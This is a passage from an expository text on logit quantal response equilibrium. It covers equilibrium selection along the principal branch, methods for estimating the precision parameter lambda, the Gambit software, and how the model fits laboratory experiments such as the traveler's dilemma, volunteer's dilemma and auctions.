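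The reverse does not hold, since some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit equilibria. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) gives an example from the minority game, in which three players each choose one of two sides and a player wins by being alone on a side. If one player is on each side, the third loses either way, so every mixture by the third player gives a Nash equilibrium. With logit noise, the other two players each choose the opposite side with a probability that shrinks exponentially as λ grows. The difference between the third player's expected payoffs from the two sides therefore shrinks much faster than λ grows, so the third player's probability of choosing each side tends to one half. The only other mixtures that arise as limits are the two in which the third player chooses a side for certain, which logit equilibria approach along different paths.

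These gaps disappear if the payoffs can also change slightly. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) considers together all games with the same players and actions, and pairs every possible payoff table with its equilibria. It proves that the set of logit pairs uniformly approximates the set of Nash pairs as λ grows. Therefore, even if a game's logit equilibria do not approach one of its Nash equilibria, that Nash equilibrium is close to a logit equilibrium of a slightly different game when λ is large.

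### Several equilibria and the principal branch

Matching pennies has one equilibrium at each λ, but other games can have several. In their primer, Goeree and colleagues analyse a game in which two players each choose high effort, which costs 80 cents, or low effort, which costs 40. Each player receives $2 if both choose high effort and $1 otherwise. After costs, each earns $1.20 if both choose high effort and 60 cents if both choose low effort, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If the other player chooses high effort with probability p, high effort earns p − 0.40 dollars more on average than low effort. This difference is zero at p = 0.40, so there is a third Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses high effort 40 percent of the time.

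At λ = 10 per dollar the game has three logit equilibria, in which the probability of high effort is about 2 percent, 33 percent and 99.7 percent. As λ decreases, the two lower equilibria move closer together until they meet at about 18 percent, when λ is about 6.9. Below that λ only the high-effort equilibrium exists, and its probability of high effort falls to one half as λ falls to zero.

Bland and Turocy explain why this pattern is typical. At almost every λ, almost every game has an odd number of logit equilibria, and these form smooth curves as λ varies. One curve, the *principal branch*, starts from uniform random play at λ = 0. Every other curve joins two Nash equilibria at infinite λ and turns back at some finite λ, as the lower curve in the effort game does at λ = 6.9. The principal branch may also double back. In almost every game it leads to a single Nash equilibrium, and McKelvey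 and Palfrey proposed it as a way to select among multiple equilibria. In the effort game it selects high effort.

The exceptions are games with an exact balance. If high effort cost 50 cents more than low effort instead of 40, random play would be an equilibrium at every λ, and at λ = 4 it would split into three equilibria, with neither effort level favoured. Harris, McCallum and Harré prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that logit equilibria of two-player games with two actions each can appear or vanish in only two ways. At a *fold*, two equilibria meet and disappear, as at λ = 6.9. At a *cusp*, one equilibrium becomes three.

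Adding players can change which equilibrium the principal branch leads to. With three players, high effort pays only if both others choose it, so it is worth p² − 0.40 more than low effort. If the others choose at random, high effort earns 15 cents less than low effort on average, and the principal branch leads to low effort. The high-effort equilibrium exists only when λ is above about 5.3. With enough noise, the only equilibrium in the three-player game has players choosing high effort less than 50 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues attribute this result to the two-player game, where noise instead removes the low-effort equilibrium.

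In both effort games the principal branch leads to the action that does better when everyone else chooses at random. In two-player games this matches Harsanyi and Selten's older criterion of *risk dominance*, which favours the equilibrium where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) proves that in games with two players and two actions each, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium if the equilibria satisfy a monotonicity property. But Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that following the quantal response equilibria to their limit can also lead to the other equilibrium.

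Logit selection can differ from risk dominance when one player has much more at stake than the other. Suppose Row and Column earn money only if both choose A or both choose B. Row gets $3 at A and $1 at B, and Column gets $40 at A and $60 at B. The product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 120 at A and 60 at B, so A is risk-dominant. At λ = 0.1 per dollar, Row plays almost at random because Row's stakes are so small, while Column already plays B about 73 percent of the time. As λ rises, Column moves further towards B, Row follows, and the principal branch ends at B. Doubling all of one player's payoffs does not change risk dominance, but it can change the logit selection because both players share one λ.

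The selection also depends on how the game lists its actions, since random play gives each listed action the same probability. If the two-player effort game offered low effort as two identical buttons, players would start by choosing high effort with probability one third instead of one half. That is below the 40 percent needed to make high effort the better choice, so the principal branch would lead to low effort.

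### Noise that feeds on itself

In the lopsided matching pennies game, when one player drifts, the other player's response partly offsets the drift. In other games, each player's errors encourage the other to move in the same direction. Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which two firms choose prices between 60 and 160 cents. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and the other must match that price and sells only a fraction α of a unit. Each firm does best by pricing just below its rival, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, whatever α is.

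When α is 0.8, undercutting gains little. If the rival charges 60, a firm that charges more earns 48 cents, at most 12 cents less than it would earn by charging 60. At λ = 0.12, a value estimated from a different game with earnings measured in cents, each higher price is at least a quarter as likely as 60. There are a hundred higher prices, so a noisy firm almost never charges exactly 60. Its rival then has a reason to charge more, because a firm with a price above 60 is now often the cheaper one. Against a rival who picks every price with equal probability, the most profitable price is about 133.

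Goeree and colleagues start from such a rival, calculate a firm's noisy response, then the noisy response to that, and so on. Unlike in the matching pennies game, these responses converge. The average price in the resulting QRE is 128 cents, more than twice the Nash price, and the laboratory average was 121. When α is 0.2, undercutting matters much more and the QRE average is 78. An equilibrium can therefore be far from the Nash equilibrium even though each player makes only modest errors. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of another game, the traveler's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of choices and the logit equilibrium is almost entirely at the top.

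### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, a strategy is a complete plan, such as "pass at the first move, then take at the third". If QRE is applied to plans, the player draws one perturbation for each plan before the game starts. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed an alternative, *agent quantal response equilibrium* (AQRE), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). They assign each point where a player moves to a separate agent, who has that player's payoffs and draws new perturbations for the actions available there. Each agent expects later agents to choose noisily too.

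When players can see all earlier moves, the equilibrium can be worked out backwards from the last move. Take the three-move centipede game with selfish players and a λ of 0.25 per dollar. At the last move, the first player gets $16 from taking and $8 from passing, so takes 88 percent of the time. One move earlier, the second player gets $8 from taking. Passing brings $4 if the first player then takes and $32 if not, an average of $7.34, so the second player takes only 54 percent of the time. At the first move, taking pays $4 and passing pays $7.98 on average, so the first player takes only 27 percent of the time. Passing at the start pays more on average because the other player may err later, even though both players are selfish. As λ grows, the first player's probability of taking immediately approaches 1.

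The perturbations apply to individual moves, so two games that differ only in how they divide the same decision into steps can have different equilibria. This contradicts the *invariance principle*, under which such differences should not matter. McKelvey and Palfrey point to experiments in which they affect behavior.

With noise of unlimited range, AQRE also specifies what players believe after every move in a sequential game. Without noise, an equilibrium can give a move probability zero, and probability theory then doesn't determine what players should believe if the move occurs. The noise gives every move a positive probability, so beliefs always follow from the probabilities. As λ goes to infinity, logit AQRE leads to a *sequential equilibrium*, in which every player's choice is optimal at every point of the game given their beliefs, and in almost every game it selects just one such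 equilibrium.

When players choose among whole plans with logit noise, the limit as precision goes to infinity can fail Selten's requirement that an equilibrium be robust to small mistakes by opponents. In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a perturbed version of logit QRE that guarantees this robustness. Because the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game, they rewrite the problem in terms of sequences of moves and follow a smooth path from random play to the equilibrium.

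## Why the model is easy to fit to laboratory data

For a given game and precision λ, a logit equilibrium assigns a probability to every action. To fit the model to laboratory data, researchers look for the λ whose equilibrium probabilities come closest to how often subjects chose each action.

The experimenter sets the payoff table, so only the noise has to be estimated. An economist using market data to study firms' prices would also have to estimate the firms' profits. Noise of unlimited range also gives every action a positive probability, so no observed choice can make the likelihood zero. Bland notes in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this matters most in games with a strictly dominated action, one that pays less than some other action whatever the other players do, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

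A single parameter covers the range from uniform random play to Nash equilibrium. The logit formula also gives λ a simple meaning in the data. Dividing one action's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives

ln(Pⱼ / Pₖ) = λ(Uⱼ − Uₖ).

If the expected payoffs are known, λ is the slope of a line relating the log odds to the payoff difference. Economists have estimated slopes like this since McFadden's work on commuters, and standard statistics packages can estimate them.

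Researchers can also add unknown parameters to the payoffs, such as the value a bidder places on winning an auction for its own sake, and estimate them together with λ. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, regards this as the real strength of the logit model. The noise accounts for the scatter in the choices, and the added parameters describe what the subjects want.

### Calculating λ from observed frequencies

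Suppose subjects play the matching pennies game with X = 9 and choose Up 75 percent of the time and Left 30 percent of the time. Given Column's choices, Up is worth 12 × 0.30 − 2 = $1.60 more to Row than Down. The log odds of Up are ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so Row's λ is 1.10 / 1.60, or about 0.69 per dollar. Given Row's choices, Left is worth 2 − 4 × 0.75 = −$1.00 to Column relative to Right. The log odds of Left are ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85, so Column's λ is −0.85 / −1.00, or about 0.85 per dollar.

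For any noise distribution, Goeree and colleagues apply the inverse of the distribution function to the observed probability, divide by λ, and set the result equal to the payoff difference.

The model has fitted two frequencies exactly with two parameters, which is not much of an achievement but is not guaranteed either. If subjects chose Left only 10 percent of the time, Down would be worth 80 cents more to Row than Up. A Row who still chose Up 75 percent of the time would need a negative λ, which the model does not allow. With a separate λ for each player, the model can fit the frequencies exactly only if each player chooses the better action more often. In this game, that means Up more than half the time and Left between one sixth and one half of the time, which covers one sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies.

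With three actions, even one player's choices can conflict with the formula. If a player chooses actions worth $1, $2 and $3 with frequencies of 10, 30 and 60 percent, the $1 and $2 actions imply a λ of 1.10 and the $2 and $3 actions imply a λ of 0.69, so no single λ fits all three frequencies.

Researchers usually give all players the same λ. The model then allows only the pairs of frequencies on the curve from random play to the Nash equilibrium. The pair 75 and 30 percent is not on that curve, so the researcher has to find the point on it that fits best.

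### Solving for the equilibrium at each λ

Bland and Turocy compare two ways of finding the common λ that makes the data most likely. One of them, which they call the equilibrium correspondence approach, goes back to McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper. The researcher picks a λ, solves for the equilibrium probabilities, and calculates the log-likelihood of the observed choices under those probabilities. The researcher then repeats this for other values of λ and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood. With 100 choices by each player in the example, the results are:

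| λ (per dollar) | Up | Left | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −138.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.37 | −118.5 |
| 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.29 | −117.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −117.7 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.17 | −135.8 |

The best common λ is about 0.81, between the separate values for Row and Column.

McKelvey and Palfrey searched over a grid of values for λ, which runs into numerical trouble when λ is large. Bland and Turocy recommend following the curve of equilibria instead. The algorithm starts at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is uniform play. It takes a short step in the curve's direction, then uses Newton's method to correct the result until the equilibrium equations hold again. If the correction needs many rounds, the next step is shorter. Bland works with the logarithms of the probabilities, because otherwise a step can produce a probability below zero or above one. The curve's direction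 also determines whether the likelihood is rising or falling, so finding the best λ takes almost no extra computation.

The calculation gets slow in large games. Every action has some chance of being chosen, so computing expected payoffs means averaging over every combination of actions. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, and the algorithm must also compute how much each expected payoff changes with each probability. With two players, these rates of change are fixed numbers from the payoff table. Bland and Turocy traced the curve for an auction with two bidders, 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

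### Substituting the observed frequencies

Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu avoided the equilibrium calculation in a 2005 study of auctions. Their method, the *empirical payoff approach*, uses the fact that players in a QRE have correct beliefs. If the data come from a QRE, the observed frequencies are good estimates of what each player expected the others to do. The researcher uses these frequencies to calculate each action's expected payoff, as in the inversion above, then holds the payoffs fixed and finds the λ whose logit probabilities make the data most likely. This turns the game into a set of separate decisions, so the calculation is quick even with hundreds of actions.

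In the example, the payoff differences stay at $1.60 for Row and −$1.00 for Column. The best-fitting common λ is about 0.74, which gives probabilities of 76 percent for Up and 32 percent for Left. These probabilities are not an equilibrium. If Column played Left 32 percent of the time, Up would be worth about $1.88 more than Down, and a Row player with a λ of 0.74 would choose Up 80 percent of the time rather than 76.

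Bland and Turocy prove that the equilibrium and empirical payoff approaches give the same answer if the observed frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium. The two therefore agree closely on a large enough sample from a logit equilibrium. Otherwise they can disagree, because they search along different curves. The equilibrium approach searches along the curve from random play to Nash equilibrium, and the empirical payoff approach searches along a curve from random play to the best response to the data. In matching pennies, that best response has each player choosing one action with certainty, which is far from the Nash equilibrium.

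The two approaches' estimates differ most strikingly for another lopsided matching pennies game, run by Jack Ochs. Its Nash equilibrium has 50 percent Up and 20 percent Left. In the last four periods, subjects chose Up 45.5 percent of the time and Left 28.5 percent. The equilibrium approach estimates an infinite λ, meaning Nash play, and the empirical payoff approach estimates a λ of zero, meaning random play. Given the other player's choices, Up was slightly better than Down for Row, and Left was slightly better than Right for Column. Both players chose the better action less than half the time, so with payoffs held fixed, any positive λ fits worse than zero. Near a mixed equilibrium, players are almost indifferent, and a small change in the frequencies can reverse which action is better. The empirical payoff approach can therefore estimate a λ of zero however close play is to the equilibrium.

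Differences this large are rare when the model is true. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays of Ochs's game from a logit equilibrium with λ = 1.5. The average estimate was 1.50 with the equilibrium approach and 1.35 with the empirical payoff approach, and the empirical payoff estimate was lower in 86 of the samples. Chance mattered much more than the choice of method in samples of this size, with individual estimates from the equilibrium approach ranging from 0 to 5.2.

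A bias is more harmful if it differs between the conditions an experiment compares. Bland and Turocy simulated an auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays their own bid. They used two sets of possible values, one slightly higher than the other, and a true λ of 16 for both. The median estimate of λ under the empirical payoff approach was 12.9 with the low values and 15.0 with the high ones, against 16.1 and 16.2 under the equilibrium approach. A researcher using the empirical payoff approach could therefore conclude that bidders were less precise when values were low, although the simulated bidders were equally precise. The bias in other parameters was smaller. When the simulation added a joy of winning worth 1, the median estimate of it under the empirical payoff approach was 0.96 with the low values and 1.00 with the high ones.

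The estimate is usually too low, but Bland and Turocy prove that in some games it is too high. In *Application*, a textbook chapter that reanalyses his own earlier experiment, Bland writes that he would not have used the shortcut if he had known about these problems.

The empirical payoff approach does have an advantage in games with several equilibria. In the two-player effort game, high effort is worth p − 0.40 dollars more than low effort if the other player chooses high effort with probability p. Suppose that subjects choose high effort 5 percent of the time. The principal branch contains only equilibria with at least 50 percent high effort, so the best fit on it is random play, with a λ of zero. But the data exactly match a logit equilibrium on a separate branch, with a λ of about 8.4. The empirical payoff approach gives this estimate directly, while someone using the equilibrium approach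 has to know about the separate branch and search it. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, proposes a simulation method that can handle several equilibria.

### Software

Most of this work no longer requires custom programming. The Gambit Project distributes free, open-source software that fits quantal response models. The user enters the payoff table and the number of times subjects chose each action, and Gambit returns λ, the fitted probabilities and the log-likelihood. For games with several moves, it fits agent QRE. Its estimation function, *pygambit.qre.logit_estimate*, can also use the empirical payoff approach, but according to the manual those estimates usually deviate systematically. By default the function searches only the principal branch, so it would report a λ of zero in the effort game example.

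Gambit takes choice counts as input because the number of choices affects the strength of the evidence, although it does not change the best-fitting λ. The Gambit Project's tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* uses 128 choices per player for the first 16 periods of Ochs's experiment and reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's λ estimate of about 1.85. Their published log-likelihoods are exactly ten times as large as the tutorial's, so a statistical test based on them would be ten times as sensitive to any lack of fit.

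### Comparing λ between games

Researchers often want to know whether subjects are more precise in one game than in another, or whether precision improves with experience. These comparisons require a common unit of money, because the size of the precision parameter λ depends on that unit. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore converted the payoffs of the experiments they analysed into 1982 cents. Their estimates of λ still differed widely. They were about 0.25 in one game and about 1.3 in another, and the four estimates for Ochs's game ranged from about 1.6 to infinity.

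Noise invariance, unlike a change of units, implies that λ should be the same at different stakes, so doubling the payoffs should make subjects noticeably more accurate. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, varied the size of the payoffs in matching-pennies-like games without changing the Nash equilibrium, and found little support for this prediction.

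Adding risk aversion to the model also makes λ harder to interpret. Payoffs are then measured in utility, whose units depend on how risk-averse the subjects are, so the meaning of λ changes with the estimate of risk aversion.

Goeree and colleagues see no reason to expect a λ estimated in one experiment to predict well in another with different subjects and payment rules, though it sometimes does, as with the λ of 0.12 in their pricing game. The case for using a single λ is stronger within one experiment, where the same people play several games for the same kind of payment.

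### Subjects who differ

A common λ treats all the subjects as equally precise, which they probably are not. Suppose that half of them have a λ of 0.2 per dollar and the other half a λ of 2, so that the average is 1.1. In a choice between two actions, the λ that reproduces the pooled frequencies depends on the payoff gap:

| Payoff gap | Better action, λ = 0.2 | Better action, λ = 2 | Better action, pooled | Single λ that fits |
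|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| $1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| $3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| $10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The pooled λ is close to the subjects' average when the gap is small. When the gap is large, the precise subjects almost never make a mistake, so the others make nearly all the mistakes and determine the estimate. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that in symmetric games with two actions the pooled λ is below the subjects' average unless all subjects have the same λ. The result holds for logit and for any other exchangeable noise whose distribution has a single peak. Golman's numerical examples show the same bias with more actions.

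The bias complicates comparisons between games. Someone who analysed the four choices in the table separately would conclude that subjects become less precise as the stakes rise, even though each subject's λ stays the same. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey extended QRE to let precision vary, and the extended model fitted their data significantly better than the version with a single λ.

Subjects can also differ in how they understand the game. In the experiment that Bland reanalyses, subjects played two games at the same time against the same opponent. Bland's model assumes that a fraction φ of subjects treat each game separately, while the rest add up the earnings from both games before choosing. Each type has its own noisy response, but both face opponents drawn from the same mixed population, so their equilibrium choice probabilities have to be solved for together.

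Bland then has to decide whether each subject keeps one type throughout or may switch between decisions. If types are fixed, the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all of a subject's choices under each type, then averages the two products using φ. If subjects may switch, the averaging happens at every choice. Pooled counts cannot distinguish these cases because they do not record which choices came from the same person. Treating repeated choices by one person as independent draws also makes an estimate look more reliable than it is.

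### Judging the fit

The usual finding that QRE fits better than Nash equilibrium is weak evidence for QRE on its own. The principal branch runs from random play to a Nash equilibrium, so its best-fitting point fits at least as well as either.

A stricter test compares the model with the observed frequencies, which give the highest log-likelihood any theory can reach. In the X = 9 example, that maximum is −117.3, and the best common λ gives −117.5. With 100 choices per player, a standard likelihood-ratio test would not reject a common λ. It would reject it at the 5 percent level if the same frequencies came from more than about 1,200 choices per player. A model can therefore pass the test because it is accurate or because the sample is small.

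Several explanations can also fit the same data equally well. Separate values of λ for Row and Column fit the example's frequencies exactly, and so does a common λ of 0.85 if Row is risk averse and values the $9 prize at about $8. Normal noise also fits exactly if the difference between the two perturbations has a standard deviation of $2.37 for Row and $1.91 for Column. Haile and colleagues show that if the noise can have any distribution, an exact fit is always possible in a single game.

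Goeree and colleagues answer that researchers nearly always assume i.i.d. noise and apply the same model to all the treatments in an experiment, which restricts the predictions much more. With λ estimated at 0.81 from the game with a $9 prize, the model predicts that subjects will choose Up 90 percent of the time and Left 21 percent when the prize is $19, and the researcher has no parameter left to adjust if they do not.

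## What the model has explained in experiments, and where it has missed

McKelvey and Palfrey first fitted the logit model in 1995, using data from other researchers' earlier experiments. Several of these games have only a mixed Nash equilibrium. In Barry O'Neill's card game from 1987, two players each hold a joker, an ace, a two and a three, and each lays down one card. The row player wins if both play the joker or if they play different number cards, counting the ace as a number. The column player wins otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, each player plays the joker 40 percent of the time and each of the other cards 20 percent.

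In O'Neill's experiment, Row players chose the joker about 36 percent of the time and Column players about 43 percent, while the Nash equilibrium has both at 40 percent. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated a λ of about 1.3 per 1982 cent, and the logit equilibrium at that λ also gives 36 and 43 percent. Noise draws both players towards random play, in which the joker has a probability of 25 percent. When Row plays the joker less than 40 percent of the time, the joker becomes Column's safest card, since it loses only to another joker. This incentive outweighs the effect of noise on Column, who therefore plays the joker more than 40 percent of the time. The deviations from Nash are only three or four percentage points, but the model matches the direction of both with one parameter.

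Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel ran a similar game with five actions in 1992, which gave a λ of about 0.25. At that precision, an action worth one cent more than another is 1.3 times as likely to be chosen, compared with 3.7 times in O'Neill's game. The model describes both experiments only if the researcher estimates the precision separately for each.

McKelvey and Palfrey also looked for signs of learning by dividing the rounds of Ochs's lopsided matching pennies game into blocks. Turocy recomputed their estimates, which can be compared with the Nash equilibrium of 50 percent Up and 20 percent Left:

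| Periods | Observed Up | Observed Left | λ (per 1982 cent) | Fitted Up | Fitted Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.85 | 0.616 | 0.383 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.610 | 0.405 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 | 0.614 | 0.301 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The model fits the third block almost perfectly but overpredicts Up by nine points in the first. Estimated precision, λ, falls before it rises, so the evidence for learning is mixed. In the last block, which has only four periods, the estimate of λ is infinite because the Nash equilibrium is the closest the model can get to the data. This doesn't show that subjects had learned to play the equilibrium.

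### Games that pull choices towards the middle

Goeree and colleagues illustrate the model on two experiments by Russell Cooper and his co-authors, using a λ of 0.4 per unit of payoff. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 8 each, two defectors earned 3.5 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned nothing. Subjects met a new partner each time. In the second half of the session, they cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time, although cooperating always paid less than defecting.

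If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays 3.5 − 1.5p less than defecting. The equilibrium condition is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.4(3.5 − 1.5p))),

and its solution is about 22 percent. The same λ gives about 16 percent for a prisoner's dilemma with larger gains from defecting, in which James Andreoni and John Miller observed cooperation of 10 to 20 percent in all but the first and last periods.

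These tests are weak because, as Goeree and colleagues point out, the model can produce any cooperation rate below one half in a prisoner's dilemma if λ is free to vary.

Cooper's second game, the battle of the sexes, gives the model less room. Each player either insists on a favourite outcome or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first earns 6 and the second earns 2. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium each player gives way 25 percent of the time. Giving way is worth 2 − 8p more than insisting if the other player gives way with probability p, so the logit condition at λ = 0.4 is

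p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(2 − 8p))).

In the model's solution, players give way about 39 percent of the time, and subjects did so 37 percent of the time. Noise raises the equilibrium rate from 25 percent towards 50 percent, but insisting becomes more profitable as people give way more often, which stops the rise. Under any i.i.d. noise, the symmetric equilibrium rate lies between 25 and 50 percent, so a rate of 15 percent among subjects would have contradicted the model at any value of λ.

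The model's success in two experiments with the same λ of 0.4 is suggestive, but Goeree and colleagues chose that value for illustration and did not estimate it from one experiment to predict the other.

The *volunteer's dilemma* allows a sharper comparison because Nash equilibrium and the logit model disagree about the direction of an effect. If at least one member of a group volunteers, everyone gains 80 cents, but each volunteer pays 20 cents. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people in larger groups volunteer so much less often that the chance of having no volunteer at all rises with the size of the group. Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith ran the game with groups of up to 12 people. The precision they estimated keeps each person's chance of volunteering at 10 percent or more, which corresponds to a λ of about 11 per dollar. At that λ the two theories predict:

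| Group size | Nash: each person volunteers | Logit: each person volunteers | Nash: nobody volunteers | Logit: nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

In a laboratory volunteer's dilemma, groups without a volunteer became steadily rarer as group size rose from 3 to 12. Some people volunteer by mistake or for reasons outside the payoff table, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one of them. Nash equilibrium predicts the opposite trend, which no finite λ can reproduce in very large groups, so the experiment could have contradicted the model.

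### The traveler's dilemma and a prediction made in advance

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 80 and 200 cents. The experimenter pays both of them the lower claim, adds a reward of R cents for the player who made it, and takes a penalty of R cents from the other. Claiming one cent less than the other player is profitable if R is more than one cent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80, whether R is 5 or 80.

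Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran the game in 1999 with six values of R. They estimated one λ, of about 0.12 per cent, for all six. The average claims in the later rounds were close to these:

| Reward or penalty R (cents) | Nash | Logit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 183 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 174 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 149 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 133 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
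| 80 | 80 | 88 | 81 |

When the penalty R is small, a player who claims well above the other loses only a few cents, so noisy players often make high claims, which gives others a reason to claim more too. When R is large, players lose too much from such errors for this process to start. The model accounts for claims near both ends of the range with one parameter. Its largest miss is at an R of 20, where the average claim was 30 cents below the prediction and also below the average for an R of 25. The model cannot produce that reversal because it predicts lower claims as R rises. The reversal may reflect differences between the small groups that played each version.

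The researchers then used this λ to predict behaviour in the pricing game, in which the firm with the higher price sells only a fraction α of a unit. The logit model's prediction was within 7 cents of the average price when α was 0.8. When α was 0.2, the model predicted 78 cents and subjects averaged about 69. Both experiments used the same subject pool and the same random matching, which favoured a stable λ. The predictions still deserve more weight than a fit, because the researchers did not use the pricing data to estimate λ.

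Goeree and colleagues compare these results with *level-k* reasoning, which does not assume equilibrium. A level-1 player best-responds to someone who picks every price with equal probability, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. When α is 0.2, levels 1 to 3 predict prices of 90, 89 and 88, close to the first-round average of 88. Prices then fell as subjects learned how often rivals undercut them. Level-k describes the first round better and the logit equilibrium describes the later rounds better, as one would expect if play approaches equilibrium with experience.

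### Auctions and risk aversion

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey designed an auction experiment in 2002 around the size of mistakes. Each of two bidders learned a private value and bid a whole number of dollars, and the higher bidder won and paid that bid. The possible values were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 dollars in one treatment and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 dollars in the other. If bidders care only about average earnings, the Nash bids are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars in both treatments.

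The costs of deviating from these bids are different. Take the second-highest value, for which the Nash bid is $4, against a rival who plays the equilibrium:

| Bid | Expected earnings, value $8 | Expected earnings, value $9 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2.92 | $3.50 |
| $4 | $3.00 | $3.75 |
| $5 | $2.75 | $3.67 |

With the lower values, bidding a dollar too little costs 8 cents and bidding a dollar too much costs 25. With the higher values, the costs are reversed. Nash equilibrium predicts the same bids in both treatments, while the logit model predicts higher bids when overbidding costs less.

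Subjects did bid more in the treatment with the higher values, which supports the idea that people make an error more often when it costs them less. But they also overbid in the treatment with the lower values, where noise alone should have led to more underbidding. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey therefore combined the logit model with risk aversion, and the combination fitted both treatments well. A higher bid sacrifices some profit for a better chance of winning, which appeals to a risk-averse bidder. If the utility of money is its square root, a bidder with a value of $8 should bid $5 instead of $4 against the same rival.

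Risk aversion is not the only taste that raises bids, since bidders might also enjoy winning. Support for it comes partly from other games. Turocy's notebook includes a version of matching pennies that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used to study risk aversion, with payoffs in cents:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row: Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up is Row's safe action, because it always pays 160 or 200, and Left is Column's safe action. If players care only about average earnings, Up is better for Row when Column plays Left less than 47 percent of the time, and Left is better for Column when Row plays Up more than 53 percent of the time. Under i.i.d. noise, players choose the better action more than half the time. The model therefore cannot predict that both players choose the safe action more than half the time, because Row would do so only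 if Column played Left less than 47 percent of the time.

With square-root utility the thresholds move to 65 and 35 percent, and both players can favour the safe action in equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey estimated risk aversion and λ together in various games of this type and reported that the combined model explained the choices very well. The estimate of risk aversion was stable across the games and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices. The agreement with lotteries is the best evidence that the risk-aversion parameter measures a preference and doesn't just absorb the errors of the logit formula, because a lottery has no opponent and no equilibrium.

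### One λ at different stakes

McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey tested noise invariance in games resembling matching pennies. In one game, Row won 9 units for Up and Left and 1 unit for Down and Right, and Column won 1 unit for either of the other two combinations. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left 10 percent of the time. Another game had the same payoffs multiplied by four.

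Subjects chose Up about 64 percent of the time and Left about 24 percent in the smaller game. Higher stakes should have moved both frequencies towards the Nash equilibrium. In the larger game, Up fell to about 59 percent, but Left rose slightly, to about 26 percent. In the logit equilibrium, Left falls steadily towards 10 percent as precision grows, so Left moved in the wrong direction.

The smaller game also shows why a common λ fits badly. Given Column's choices, Up was worth 1.41 units more to Row than Down, and Row chose Up 64 percent of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4 per unit. Given Row's choices, Right was worth 0.29 units more to Column than Left, and Column chose Right 76 percent of the time, which implies a λ of about 4. Row's λ is about a tenth of Column's, even though Row had more at stake. Risk aversion could explain part of the gap, since it reduces the appeal of Row's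 large prize. Differences between subjects could also contribute, since they lower a pooled λ most when the stakes are high.

Data from volunteer's dilemma experiments give direct evidence that subjects differ. Some people would volunteer more often than others by chance even if everyone had the same probability of volunteering, but Goeree, Holt and Smith found that the variance between people was about ten times what chance would produce. A model with a single λ matched the average volunteering rates fairly well but could not produce that variance. A model with three parameters, one for the noise and two for the distribution of a personal taste across subjects, came close to matching it.

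Centipede games have the same problem more severely, because the stakes change within the game. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, a player who takes at the first move earns 40 cents, and the prize doubles at each later move. At the last move, the second player earns $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. Subjects who reached that point took 75 percent of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.69 per dollar.

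Working backwards from the last move with this λ gives agent QRE predictions for the earlier moves:

| Move | Observed rate of taking | Logit, λ = 0.69 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
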